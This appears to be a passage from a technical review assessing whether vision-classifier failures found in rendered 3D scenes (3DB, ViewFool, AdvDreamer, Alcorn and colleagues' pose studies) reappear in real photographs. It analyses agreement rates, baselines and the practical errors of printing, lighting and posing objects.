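Leclerc and colleagues tested 3DB by rebuilding some of its rendered scenes in a studio. They modeled the room in 3D, using reference pictures to match its shape and materials, and reproduced its lighting with a high-resolution panoramic image that records how much light arrives from each direction.

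Leclerc and colleagues used eight objects, including a mug, a bowl, a sandal, a hammer and a drill, according to their blog post. Some came from YCB, a collection of household objects with ready-made 3D models. They bought the others online and scanned them in 3D. Such scanning can't measure how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections as if they were painted on the object, so the researchers adjusted the scanned surfaces by hand.

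They then rendered each object in many realistic positions and orientations in the virtual studio and ran ResNet-18 on the renders. For each object, they picked five renders that ResNet-18 misclassified and five that it classified correctly, for a total of 80 scenes.

To rebuild a scene, the researchers put the object roughly in place and opened a phone app they had written for this. The app lays a translucent copy of the render over the live camera view, and the user can fade the copy or reduce it to outlines. The researchers adjusted the scene until the two views lined up as closely as possible, photographed it with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro, and ran ResNet-18 on the photo.

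The agreement rate was 85%, or about 68 of the 80 pairs. A pair counted as agreement if ResNet-18 labeled both images correctly or both incorrectly, even if the two wrong labels differed, such as "bucket" for the rendered mug and "pill bottle" for the photographed one.

### How many of the failures came back

Leclerc and colleagues split each object's agreement rate into two predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs ResNet-18 also classified correctly. The negative predictive value is the reappearance rate. They chart both values for each object, but the only overall figure they state is the 85%.

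That figure limits the possible range of the overall reappearance rate. Of the 80 scenes, 40 had failed as renders and 40 had passed. At most 40 of the 68 agreements can come from the passing scenes, so at least 28 of the 40 failures reappeared. The rate is therefore between 70% and 100%, and it is 85% if the two kinds of scene agreed equally often.

The limits also determine how far the rate exceeds its baseline, the error rate on photographs of scenes whose renders had passed. If only 28 of the 40 failures reappeared, all 40 passing scenes passed again, so the rate is 70% and the baseline is zero. If all 40 failures reappeared, 12 of the 40 passing scenes failed as photographs, so the rate is 100% and the baseline is 30%. The difference is 70 percentage points in both cases and in every case between them.

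The difference between the reappearance rate and the baseline can't be due to some objects being harder to recognise. Each object supplied five scenes to each group, so an object that ResNet-18 never recognised in photographs would raise both rates equally. The position and orientation of the object must therefore have affected the render and the photograph in similar ways. This is the best evidence available that failures found by searching over poses are not just artefacts of rendering, although it comes from one classifier, one room and eight objects.

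The results for individual objects are much less certain. Each object's predictive value depends on five photographs, so a single photograph moves it by 20 percentage points. Leclerc and colleagues found that the renders were more predictive for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metal ones such as the hammer and the drill. They suggest that more accurate surface models might help, but say this would need a larger study. The explanation is plausible because metal reflects its surroundings, so a small error in the virtual room would show up on it. However, one or two photographs per object could have created much of the difference.

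The choice of scenes could also have affected the result. The researchers don't explain how they picked the five failures for each object. If they favoured renders that ResNet-18 got wrong with high confidence, an error of a few degrees in placing the object would have mattered less than for a typical failure, and the 85% would be too optimistic.

The photographs tested only position and orientation in one room. The search with 3DB had also found weaknesses to background and surface texture, but nobody rebuilt those scenes with real objects. ResNet-18's average accuracy against a background called "gray pier" was a fifth of its accuracy against one called "factory yard". Replacing an object's surface with animal skin made ResNet-18 misclassify 90% to 95% of the renders it had classified correctly. Leclerc and colleagues did compare two rendered findings about the mug with existing ImageNet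 photographs. As in the renders, ResNet-18 was less accurate when the handle was hidden and when the camera was higher up.

### What the renders would miss

The researchers chose the renders for the studio test so that half were failures. In an ordinary search, the share of failures depends on what the search finds, and that share affects how many real failures a tester would overlook.

As an illustration, if both predictive values were 85% and a classifier failed on 20% of 1,000 rendered scenes, 170 of the 200 rendered failures would reappear in photographs. The classifier would get the other 800 renders right but fail on photographs of 15% of those scenes, or 120. A tester who photographed only the rendered failures would therefore miss 120 of the 290 real failures, or 41%.

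The predictive values could also differ more from each other and still produce the 85% agreement in the studio. The table adds the two extremes, using the same 1,000 scenes and 20% failure rate.

| Assumed reappearance rate | Assumed positive predictive value | Rendered failures that reappear | Real failures where the render passed | Share of real failures missed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
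| 70% | 100% | 140 | 0 | 0% | 94% |
| 85% | 85% | 170 | 120 | 41% | 85% |
| 100% | 70% | 200 | 240 | 55% | 76% |

The last row has a perfect reappearance rate and the most missed failures. To find out which row applied, a tester would have to photograph some scenes whose renders had passed. If it were the middle row, about 15 out of 100 such scenes chosen at random would fail when photographed.

### ViewFool searches for a region of bad viewpoints

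When someone tries to photograph an object from a viewpoint where the classifier fails, the camera may be slightly off, and the 3D model may differ from the object. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) designed a search that makes both problems less serious.

To reduce the mismatch between the 3D model and the real object, they photograph the object from many sides and fit a NeRF to the photographs, as Huang and colleagues later did for TT3D. This removes the need for a ready-made 3D model, but a NeRF has its own flaws, such as slightly wrong details in views far from any photograph.

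To allow for camera errors, they search for a spread of bad viewpoints instead of a single one. The search looks for the probability distribution *p* that maximises

E over *v* of [ *L*(*f*(*R*(*v*)), *y*) ] + λ*H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −E over *v* of [ log *p*(*v*) ]

A viewpoint *v* consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, and *R*(*v*) is the NeRF's render from that viewpoint. *L* is the classification loss, which is high when the classifier *f* gives the correct label *y* a low probability. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from the distribution *p*. *H* is the entropy of *p*, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ is the weight on this entropy.

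Without the entropy term, the best choice would be to put all the probability on the single worst viewpoint, because an average can never exceed the maximum. Suppose that only the compass direction of the camera can vary. In a strip 1° wide the loss is 5, and in another strip 20° wide it is 4. A distribution spread evenly over *w* degrees has an entropy of log *w*, so the narrow strip scores 5 + λ × 0 and the wide one scores 4 + λ × 3.0. With λ = 0 the narrow strip wins, and with λ = 0.5 the wide one wins by 5.5 to 5. A photographer who aims at the middle of a strip and may be off by up to 5° either way would hit the narrow strip about one time in ten and the wide one every time. (These numbers are invented. Dong and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.01.)

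A wide spread of angles also gives some protection against flaws in the NeRF. A rendering error might happen to mislead the classifier from one angle, but it is unlikely to do so across a range of angles unless the search has optimised it for this.

In practice the distribution is bell-shaped, with a mathematical transformation that keeps every viewpoint within set limits. Differentiating through a complete render would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, so Dong and colleagues used sampling to estimate how to adjust the distribution. At each step they rendered 50 viewpoints drawn from the current distribution and shifted it towards the ones with high loss. This requires only the classifier's output, so it would also work on a model whose inner workings are secret.

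### Testing ViewFool on digital objects

Before they photographed anything, Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 digital objects. They fitted a NeRF to pictures of each object, found the viewpoint at the centre of the bad region, and rendered the original digital object from that viewpoint. They call this picture "real", although it is also a render. Comparing it with the NeRF's render shows how many failures depended on the NeRF's flaws, with no camera or human error involved. The table gives the percentage of objects that each classifier got wrong. ViT-B/16 is a classifier that uses a newer design, the transformer.

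| Camera could | Entropy term | ResNet-50, NeRF | ResNet-50, original | ViT-B/16, NeRF | ViT-B/16, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | no | 60 | 44 | 55 | 31 |
| Shift | yes | 67 | 46 | 59 | 32 |
| Rotate | no | 94 | 84 | 87 | 78 |
| Rotate | yes | 96 | 92 | 91 | 85 |
| Do both | no | 96 | 87 | 91 | 77 |
| Do both | yes | 98 | 91 | 92 | 88 |

When the camera could rotate and shift, most failures on the NeRF renders also occurred on the originals. With the entropy term, ResNet-50 failed on 98 of the NeRF renders and 91 of the originals, so at least 89 of the 98 failures reappeared. When the camera could only shift, far more of the failures disappeared, perhaps because there were fewer truly bad viewpoints to find and the search ended at ones where a flaw in the NeRF caused the failure.

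The entropy term narrowed the gap between NeRF and original whenever the camera could rotate, but widened it slightly when the camera could only shift. Dong and colleagues ran the search only once for each setting, so a difference of two or three objects may be chance. The entropy term had a clearer effect on the size of the bad region. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the compass direction rose from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the share of renders in the region that ResNet-50 misclassified fell only from 92% to 89%, so the phone can be aimed much less precisely.

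But bad viewpoints are common. When Dong and colleagues picked viewpoints at random within the same limits, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of the renders and ViT-B/16 misclassified 48%, which are the baseline error rates for the search.

### Filming around the bad viewpoints

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues used eight real objects, including two warplanes and a school bus that must have been models, since they stood on white paper. They took 100 phone pictures of each object to fit its NeRF and searched for viewpoints that misled ResNet-50. They then filmed a video around the worst viewpoint, without trying to match it exactly, and extracted 100 frames.

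| Object | Frames that ResNet-50 got wrong |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| Orange | 0% |
| French loaf | 99% |

Across all objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 675 of the 800 frames, or 84%. This is the failure rate for frames near a bad viewpoint, and it includes no scenes whose renders had been classified correctly. It therefore measures something different from the 85% in the 3DB studio. As with the TT3D videos, the number of frames overstates the evidence because there were only eight objects.

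The videos have no baseline either. Dong and colleagues show ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, but report no error rate for videos filmed around randomly chosen viewpoints. If each object had a 54% chance of failing from a random viewpoint, as the digital objects did, there would be about a 6% chance that at least seven of the eight failed. The search probably did better than chance, but eight objects are too few to show by how much.

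The orange is the one clear exception, possibly because it looks much the same from every side. Leclerc and colleagues had also found that rotation matters less for round objects such as tennis balls. The paper doesn't report whether ResNet-50 mislabelled the rendered orange, so the search may have found a failure that did not reappear with the real orange, or it may not have found one.

Some of the other objects' errors may be partly due to scoring. In one of the published frames, ResNet-50 labelled the keyboard "space bar", an ImageNet class that overlaps with the keyboard class. It labelled the pineapple "plate", and the white paper under the fruit may have contributed to that. Dong and colleagues filmed four more objects without the paper (a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light). ResNet-50 also misclassified these in the published frames, but Dong and colleagues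 give no error rates for them.

The published frames suggest that a render predicts failure better than it predicts which wrong label a classifier will give. The school bus was classified as a "harmonica" in both the render and the photographs, and the chair as a "board" in both. But the street sign was classified as a "mailbox" in the render and as a "cinema", "gas pump", "unicycle" and "flagpole" in photographs from nearly the same viewpoint.

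Viewpoints that misled ResNet-50 also misled nine other classifiers, in 60% to 90% of renders. The colours that Huang and colleagues optimised freely against one classifier rarely made others predict the target label. The two results aren't directly comparable, because any wrong label counts for a viewpoint and random viewpoints already cause many errors. Still, unusual angles seem to mislead different classifiers more consistently than fine-grained patterns do. Dong and colleagues could have checked this on photographs by running the same 800 frames through the other nine classifiers, but they report results only for ResNet-50.

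### Oranges under projected light

Changes in lighting can also cause failures. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a renderer that calculates how each pixel would change if the light changed. They described the light with 49 numbers for each of the three colour channels, enough to represent brightness and colour that vary smoothly with direction, but not sharp spots of light. By adjusting those numbers, they made ResNet-101 label a rendered T-shirt "miniskirt".

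Failures caused by lighting should often persist when the camera moves. When Liu and colleagues optimised the light to mislead the classifier from one view of an object, the same light also misled it from 29% of the views they had not used. Optimising for five views raised this to 64%. When they changed the object's shape instead, the rates were 0.6% for one view and 3.6% for five.

The physical test used 500 photographs of real oranges under different projected light patterns, taken with a calibrated camera. The networks tested had been trained in three ways. All of them learned from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and two of the three groups also learned from 100 added renders.

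| Training pictures | Accuracy on the 500 photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and renders under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and renders under optimised light | 65.8% |

Each figure is an average over five networks. The extra renders improved accuracy on the oranges without lowering it on CIFAR-100's own test pictures, where all three groups scored about 77%. Renders under random light produced 36 points of the 61-point gain, and optimising the light added the other 25.

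This experiment tests whether training on such renders helps networks classify real photographs, not whether particular rendered failures reappear in them. Liu and colleagues did not pair the photographs with renders, and they don't say that the projector reproduced any light that had misled a network in a render. They also report no photographs of the oranges in plain light, so the networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone may have failed because of the projected patterns, or because an orange in a laboratory looks unlike the oranges in CIFAR-100.

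A direct test would be simple to design. A tester could render an orange under many light patterns, choose some that cause a wrong label and some that do not, project both sets onto a real orange, and compare the error rates. No such test appears to have been published. In the 3DB studio, the researchers varied the object's position and orientation but not the lighting.

### Vision-language models

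Most of the classifiers in these tests are old. Newer vision-language models were trained on far more pictures, which could include more unusual angles, but this has not removed the problem in renders. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed a faster version of ViewFool that can find several separate regions of bad viewpoints for one object. They reported that the early vision-language models CLIP and BLIP still did poorly from the viewpoints it found.

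Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) then returned to real objects in *AdvDreamer Unveils*. Their method, AdvDreamer, cuts the object out of a single photograph, fills in the background behind it, and uses a generative model to estimate the object's full 3D shape. It then rotates, shifts or resizes the object, and a second generative model blends it back into the scene with suitable shadows. Like ViewFool, AdvDreamer searches for a distribution of bad transformations, in this case ones that lower the probability that the model being tested matches the picture with its correct description.

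Generative models can distort an object, so the search also needs to avoid pictures that are misclassified only because they are distorted. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network on 120,000 examples, rated by GPT-4o and checked by volunteers, to score how natural and physically plausible a picture is. The search favours pictures with high scores.

The researchers tested the results on 12 common objects from streets and homes. They photographed each object in its normal position, used AdvDreamer with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to find a pose likely to cause errors, and then filmed the real object in that pose. This gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP chose a label for each picture. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, identified the object in a multiple-choice question and then answered a yes-or-no question about what it was. The table shows the percentage of correct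 answers.

| Model and task | Normal photographs | Generated pictures | Frames of the real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, labelling | 100.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | 83.3 | 25.0 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 100.0 | 25.0 | 45.1 |

OpenCLIP failed on every generated picture, so its 48.7% error rate on video frames of the real objects is also the rate at which its failures reappeared, counted by frame. LLaVA-1.5's error rate is harder to interpret because the model answered some questions about the generated pictures correctly, and the paper doesn't show how well it did on those objects in the videos.

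Ruan and colleagues attribute the lost half to differences between the kinds of picture and to variation in the camera's settings and position. They still conclude that the change of pose, rather than poor image quality, caused the failures. The videos support this only partly. Real objects in bad poses often misled the models, in frames made without a generative model. But the method has to fill in the sides of the object that the original photograph doesn't show, and mistakes there could explain why OpenCLIP did so much worse on the generated pictures.

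It is also unclear how much the search contributed, since Ruan and colleagues describe no videos of the objects in random poses. In their digital tests on ImageNet photographs, random transformations lowered the accuracy of one version of OpenCLIP from 98% to 63%, and the worst pose found by the search lowered it to 18%. The 51% in the videos is closer to the result for random poses, so a video of someone turning the objects at random might have given a similar figure.

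The same pattern appears for GPT-4o, the most capable model in their digital tests. Its accuracy on questions about pictures was 75.4% for the originals, 56.3% after random transformations and 50.3% after optimised ones, so random changes accounted for about three quarters of the loss. Ruan and colleagues also tested 13 models on a set of 215 difficult pictures they had assembled. Most scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30%. The set mixes generated pictures with photographs of rebuilt poses, so the scores don't measure accuracy on photographs alone.

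GPT-4o and Claude 3 date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a test that used renders to find viewpoints that cause errors, recreated them with real objects and showed the photographs to the leading models of 2026. Results from related tasks are mixed. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that most vision-language models are worse at judging how far a task has progressed when the pictures they compare come from different viewpoints. Even GPT-5 improved only modestly when prompted to reason about progress. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the success rates of robot-control models fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera changed. But Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to human accuracy on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects, so a weakness to unusual angles isn't inevitable.

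The missing test would be better run with the original objects than with 3D-printed copies. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) compared descriptions of real household objects with descriptions of printed copies that had a similar shape but a different texture and colour. The vision-language models described the common objects well from a single viewpoint but did substantially worse on the copies. A model might fail on a plain grey print of a mug in every pose, in which case the test wouldn't show whether the tilt matters.

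## Real photographs matched to renders afterwards

The studio and video tests all began with a render and ended with a photograph of a real object. Alcorn and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, searching the internet for photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and then building a render to match each one. This method can cover objects that are hard to tip over in a studio, such as an ambulance or a trailer truck, but it doesn't test whether failures first found in renders also occur with real objects.

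### Building a render to fit a photograph

Alcorn and colleagues first used the matching procedure to check how realistic their renders were. They searched for about three photographs of each object, using details such as a car's make, model and year. They erased the object from each photograph with a Photoshop tool that fills the gap with matching background. Then they rendered the 3D model on that background and turned it by hand until its pose closely matched the original. They do not list matching the lighting as a step.

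Matching photographs to renders gave 116 pairs. Sixty show the 30 objects from the main pose experiments, and the other 56 show 17 extra objects for which the researchers had found photographs of the exact real counterpart, such as a 2014 Mercedes-Benz coupé. They found most of the renders hard to tell from photographs when seen alone, but noticed differences when they compared the two side by side.

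Inception-v3 gave the render and the photograph the same top label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%). This test is stricter than the agreement rate in the 3DB studio, which also counted two different wrong labels as agreement. Measured that way, the agreement rate for these pairs must be at least 71%.

Alcorn and colleagues don't say how many of the 40 shared labels were wrong. Most were probably right, since the researchers hadn't picked these photographs for being difficult. Agreement on correct labels reveals little, as *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper on comparing the mistakes of people and networks, also notes. The researchers also made these 56 renders with a different renderer from the one they used for their random-pose results, so we can't assume the 71.43% agreement rate applies to those results.

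### 150 photographs that had already failed

For the failure test, the researchers collected five photographs of each of the 30 objects, all misclassified by Inception-v3, and matched a render to each photograph. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's, for example because of an unusual pose, and about 55% of the renders matched to photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures.

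The size of each group is missing but can be narrowed down from the percentage. If 98.3% is a simple count, there was one exception among 58 to 60 photographs, or two among 115 to 121. If the two groups together make up the 150, the renders also failed for about 72% of all the failing photographs in the first case and 89% in the second.

Alcorn and colleagues give no rule for sorting the photographs, and they don't say whether the person sorting them already knew how the renders had scored. Moving a few borderline photographs from one group to the other could change both figures.

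### Why 98.3% is not a reappearance rate

The 98.3% is the share of failed photographs whose renders also fail. The reappearance rate is calculated from failed renders instead, so the two numbers can be very different. The table gives three invented sets of photographs of objects in odd poses, each with 60 failures.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified photographs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
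| Of these, render also misclassified | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Correctly classified photographs | 60 | 60 | 540 |
| Of these, render misclassified | 6 | 58 | 524 |
| All misclassified renders | 65 | 117 | 583 |
| Share of failing photographs whose render fails | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Reappearance rate | 91% | 50% | 10% |

In set 1, the renders usually fail only when the photographs do. In sets 2 and 3, the renders fail about 97% of the time whether or not the photographs do, so the reappearance rate is the share of photographs that fail. The experiment with 150 photographs provides values for only the first two rows, which are the same in all three sets.

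In medicine, the corresponding figures are a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct). Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, so *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating them directly from a study that includes too many people with the disease. The 150 photographs are an extreme case because all of them were failures.

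The test by Alcorn and colleagues supports the claim that Inception-v3 fails on some real photographs of objects in odd poses and usually fails on matching renders too. They claim more broadly to have verified that the poses they had discovered transfer to the real world, but they did not photograph a real object in any of the poses their search had found.

The 98.3% estimates how many real failures a tester would catch by rendering the same scenes, which the 3DB results do not establish. Renders would catch nearly all failures on odd poses but miss about 45% of those on ordinary-looking photographs. A high figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because a renderer so poor that the classifier failed on every picture would catch 100% of real failures.

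### Comparing the figures with their baselines

The natural baseline is how often renders fail when they have not been matched to a failing photograph. Median accuracy was 3.09% in the random-pose experiment, which provides the baseline for odd poses, and accuracy averaged 83.2% across 36 common views of each object, which provide the baseline for ordinary poses.

| Photographs | Matched renders that failed | Baseline failure rate of renders |
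|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 98.3% | 97% (median object), 93% (mean) |
| Like ordinary ImageNet pictures | about 55% | 17% |

The 98.3% is only 1 to 5 percentage points above its baseline. The mean is probably the fairer baseline, because each object supplied five photographs, but it hides large differences between objects. Inception-v3 was right on 49.88% of the random umbrella renders and 0.29% of the jeep renders. Five random renders would therefore all fail about 3% of the time for the umbrella and 99% of the time for the jeep. Five failures would be fairly good evidence for the umbrella and almost none for the jeep, but Alcorn and colleagues do not break the 98.3% down by object.

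The baseline for odd poses may also be too high, because the random search often placed objects far from the camera, where they looked small. The correct classifications were concentrated among the closer objects, and photographs on the internet usually show their subject at a reasonable size.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, give an idea of how much this could matter. They tested 38 networks, most of them newer than Inception-v3, on renders of 17 objects. Turning the objects around one axis at a time lowered accuracy by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views. Turning them around all three axes and varying their size lowered it by 24.5 to 78.2 points.

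A baseline of only large, close objects might therefore be well below 93%, which would make the 98.3% stronger evidence than it looks. The baseline would also need real backgrounds, because the matched renders kept the photograph's background while the random-pose renders had a plain grey one.

The classifier had very low accuracy on random poses but scored 83.2% on common views, so the artificial look of the renders is not enough on its own to cause failure. Ollikka and colleagues ran a similar check on five other networks, which scored between 91.1% and 100% on renders within 10° of upright. Neither check rules out that an artificial look does more harm when the pose is odd. A network might recognise a slightly plastic-looking bus from the front, where it has plenty of other evidence, but fail on the same bus from below.

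### What the ordinary-looking photographs add

The ordinary-looking photographs seem to be better evidence than the 98.3% figure that renders and photographs fail together. About 55% of the renders matched to these photographs failed, compared with 17% of common views in general, so the renders probably shared something that made the photographs hard to classify.

The background, rather than the object or its pose, may have caused the misclassifications. Each matched render kept the photograph's own background, while the common views had a plain white one. If, hypothetically, Inception-v3 called a street sign a "flagpole" because of a pole behind it, the matched render would contain the same pole. The researchers could have checked this by running the classifier on the empty backgrounds they had already made in Photoshop, but they report no such test.

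Safaei (2025) argues more broadly that a simulation is a reliable test only if the system bases its decisions on the same evidence in simulated and real images, and proposes a way to measure this. Even without that measure, matching wrong labels would be somewhat better evidence than matching errors. Because the classifier fails on nearly every odd pose, it would be expected to get both the photograph and the render wrong, but not to give both the same wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues show a street sign that Inception-v3 called a "spatula" in both images, and a tow truck that it called a "lawn mower" in both. They don't report how many of the 150 pairs had matching wrong labels.

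They interpret the 45% of correctly classified renders as a sign that their 3D objects are easier to recognise than the real ones. This may be true, since they had kept the best 30 of about 100 purchased models, partly because Inception-v3 recognised them with high confidence. But they picked photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and did not pick the renders in the same way, so some renders were bound to be classified correctly even if renders and photographs were equally hard. If they had picked photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, some renders would have been misclassified, and the 3D objects would have looked harder to recognise.

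### The missing photographs

A matched set of correctly classified photographs in odd poses would have filled in the missing rows of the invented table. Suppose the researchers had found 60 such photographs and made a matching render of each. If about 97% of those renders had failed too, the renders would have given almost no information about which photographs fail. If only 30% had failed, the gap between 30% and 98.3% would have shown that renders and photographs tend to fail in the same poses.

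This group would still not be enough to calculate a reappearance rate. As sets 2 and 3 show, the researchers would also have needed to know how often Inception-v3 fails on photographs of odd poses in general. They could have estimated this by choosing photographs only by pose, before running the classifier on them.

Classifiers label many photographs of turned objects correctly. In *Catastrophic Child’s Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues used a drone to photograph 460 real objects, including telephones, shoes and model trains, from eight directions each. They tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet on a held-out part of this collection, keeping only views that people still recognised as the same object. The classifiers were right on 73.7% of frontal photographs that differed only by small camera movements, and on 47.2% of photographs from other directions.

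Abbas and Deny found a much smaller effect in about 10,000 frames from videos people made while walking round common objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk round an object may not reach the strangest views. The same limit applies to the drone pictures, so neither result gives the failure rate for an overturned bus. Both do show that classifiers often label a real object correctly from an unfamiliar side, which a collection of failures alone can't show.

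### Four objects on video

Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a real mobile phone, pair of jeans, street sign and umbrella from strange angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in their usual poses, but the researchers extracted frames in which it confidently gave a wrong label. They do not report a failure rate or the number of frames, so the published examples could have come from rare or frequent errors.

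The videos show real failures even for objects that Inception-v3 handled comparatively well in simulation. The umbrella and the street sign had the highest accuracy of all 30 objects in the random renders, and the phone came fourth. But the researchers matched no renders to the video frames, so the videos can't show whether renders would have predicted these failures.

### Later comparisons that start from photographs

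Other researchers have since built synthetic copies of real pictures, usually for a different purpose. Sudhakar (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap Using Digital Twins*, photographed YCB household objects and then made a matching synthetic set to learn which differences between the two matter most when synthetic pictures replace real ones as training data. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) proposes a measure that uses a vision system's output to compare synthetic images with their real counterparts. It also notes that the objects in such pairs never line up perfectly. This matters when testing failures, because rotating an object by a few degrees can change the label a classifier gives it.

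*RealityBench* (2026) extends the comparison to current vision-language models, but its synthetic and real images are not matched pairs. It tests whether models can document physical work, and asks three questions about both synthetic frames and real photographs: the reading on a tape measure, which side of a car is visible, and how badly a panel is damaged. Across 22 models, the rank correlations between synthetic and real accuracy were 0.68, 0.79 and 0.63, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order. Results on synthetic frames are therefore a fair guide to which model will do better on photographs, but they may not reliably predict which photographs a model will get wrong, because a model could score 80% on both sets and fail in entirely different situations.

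## What printing, posing and photographing cost

Suppose a classifier labels a render of a tilted mug "bucket". The render comes from a file that describes the whole scene in numbers. To photograph the same scene, someone has to print the mug and arrange it on a table with a lamp and a camera to match those numbers. Each step adds errors that the render doesn't have.

### From the file to the photograph

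The tester first chooses between printing the mug and using a real one. Printing changes the colours, as happened with the turtle. A real mug has the right colours, but the 3D model has to match it. The tester either buys an object that comes with a model or scans one and corrects the model's shine by hand, as in the 3DB studio.

The light in the room also has to match the light in the render. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost setup for testing robot arms that puts the whole scene inside a photographer's light box, 32 inches square, with a colour temperature of about 5,600 kelvin (close to daylight). Copying the light settings from the render's file into the room wouldn't work. Even when Alcorn and colleagues moved the settings from one renderer to another, the objects looked different, and they had to adjust the light by eye.

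The choice of camera can change the label an image classifier gives an object. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) studied image classifiers on phones by photographing the same objects with different phone models. The labels often changed from phone to phone, even though average accuracy was similar. They changed much less between repeated photographs from one phone model.

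Cropping is easy to overlook. The usual preparation for an ImageNet classifier shrinks the shorter side of a picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. *A general approach to bridge the reality-gap* (Lomnitz, Hampel-Arias and colleagues, 2020) also uses this procedure. If a tester prepares the photograph this way but shrinks the whole render to 224 pixels, the mug will be 14% wider in the photograph and cover 31% more of the picture.

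| Step | What the renderer sets | What a laboratory can hold | Measured error or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D model | Every corner of the mesh | The shape of a scanned or ready-made object | No figure from the 3DB studio |
| Print | The colour of every texture point | Colours within the printer's gamut | Median colour error of 14.4 CIEDE2000 units (Shrestha and colleagues) |
| Surface finish | Shine and roughness | Whatever the material provides | No figure, but metal objects matched less well in the 3DB studio |
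| Placement | Six pose numbers | A resting pose, or a tilted one on a support | No figure from the 3DB studio |
| Light | Direction, colour and strength | A light box or a fixed set of lamps | Accuracy on renders varied by 2.3 points between bright, medium and dark light (Alcorn and colleagues) |
| Camera | An ideal lens, with no noise unless added | One phone with fixed settings | Labels changed more between phone models than between repeated photographs |
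| Cropping | The exact frame | The same crop for both pictures | 14% difference in width if the tester crops only one |

Light had little effect on accuracy, partly because Inception-v3's median accuracy on random poses was only about 3% and could not fall much further. Light had more effect on which wrong label the model gave. For a typical object, the lists of the 50 most frequent labels under the three lights had only 47% of their combined entries in common.

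Positions recorded by a simulator can be wrong even when they are given exactly. Shrestha and colleagues checked their simulator by placing nine virtual markers in a scene and comparing where they should have appeared with where they did. The object and camera coordinates were offset from each other by a constant 40 metres. Correcting this cut the average error by a factor of about a thousand, to 0.87 pixels.

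They also found four faults in their software for the physical test, each of which produced a wrong but plausible number instead of an error message. One used an assumed field of view instead of the one recorded with the photograph, which would give the wrong camera distance. Another took the decal's size from a settings file instead of from the decal itself.

### How closely the pose has to match

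To measure how sensitive Inception-v3 was to pose, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object. They changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. They recorded how many values caused a wrong label and which of those was closest to the original. The table gives the medians.

| What changed | Smallest change that caused a wrong label | Share of new values that caused a wrong label |
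|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 2.0 pixels | 42% |
| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance from the camera | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture | 81% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 10.31° | 69% |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 8.02° | 83% |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 9.17° | 81% |

Changes smaller than those in the table can also cause errors, and did for about half of the starting poses of a typical object. A hundred random angles are 3.6° apart on average, so a finer search would probably have found smaller changes that caused errors.

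On a table, the distances are small. If the picture is 300 pixels wide and shows 60 cm of the scene, 2 pixels is 4 mm. A 5.4% change in area corresponds to a change of about 2.7% in camera distance, or about 2.7 cm for a camera a metre away. Software can recentre and resize a photograph afterwards, but it can't change the mug's tilt.

The test started from correct labels, but a tester checking a found failure starts from a wrong one. Inception-v3 mislabelled about 97% of random poses, so a mug placed a few degrees away from a failing pose would probably still be mislabelled. Poor placement would affect the comparison scenes more, because the classifier had labelled their renders correctly. Some of those scenes would be mislabelled when photographed, making the renders seem less predictive than they are. With a classifier that is usually right, the main risk is missing a real failure because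 the object was poorly placed.

#### Aligning an object by hand

The 3DB researchers aligned objects by eye, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view. Khargonkar, Allu and colleagues (2023) used a similar overlay in *SCENEREPLICA* to rebuild 20 simulated scenes, each with five household objects for a robot to pick up. They first matched the robot's camera position and the table height (74.5 cm) to the simulation, then moved the objects until they lined up with a half-transparent picture of the simulated scene.

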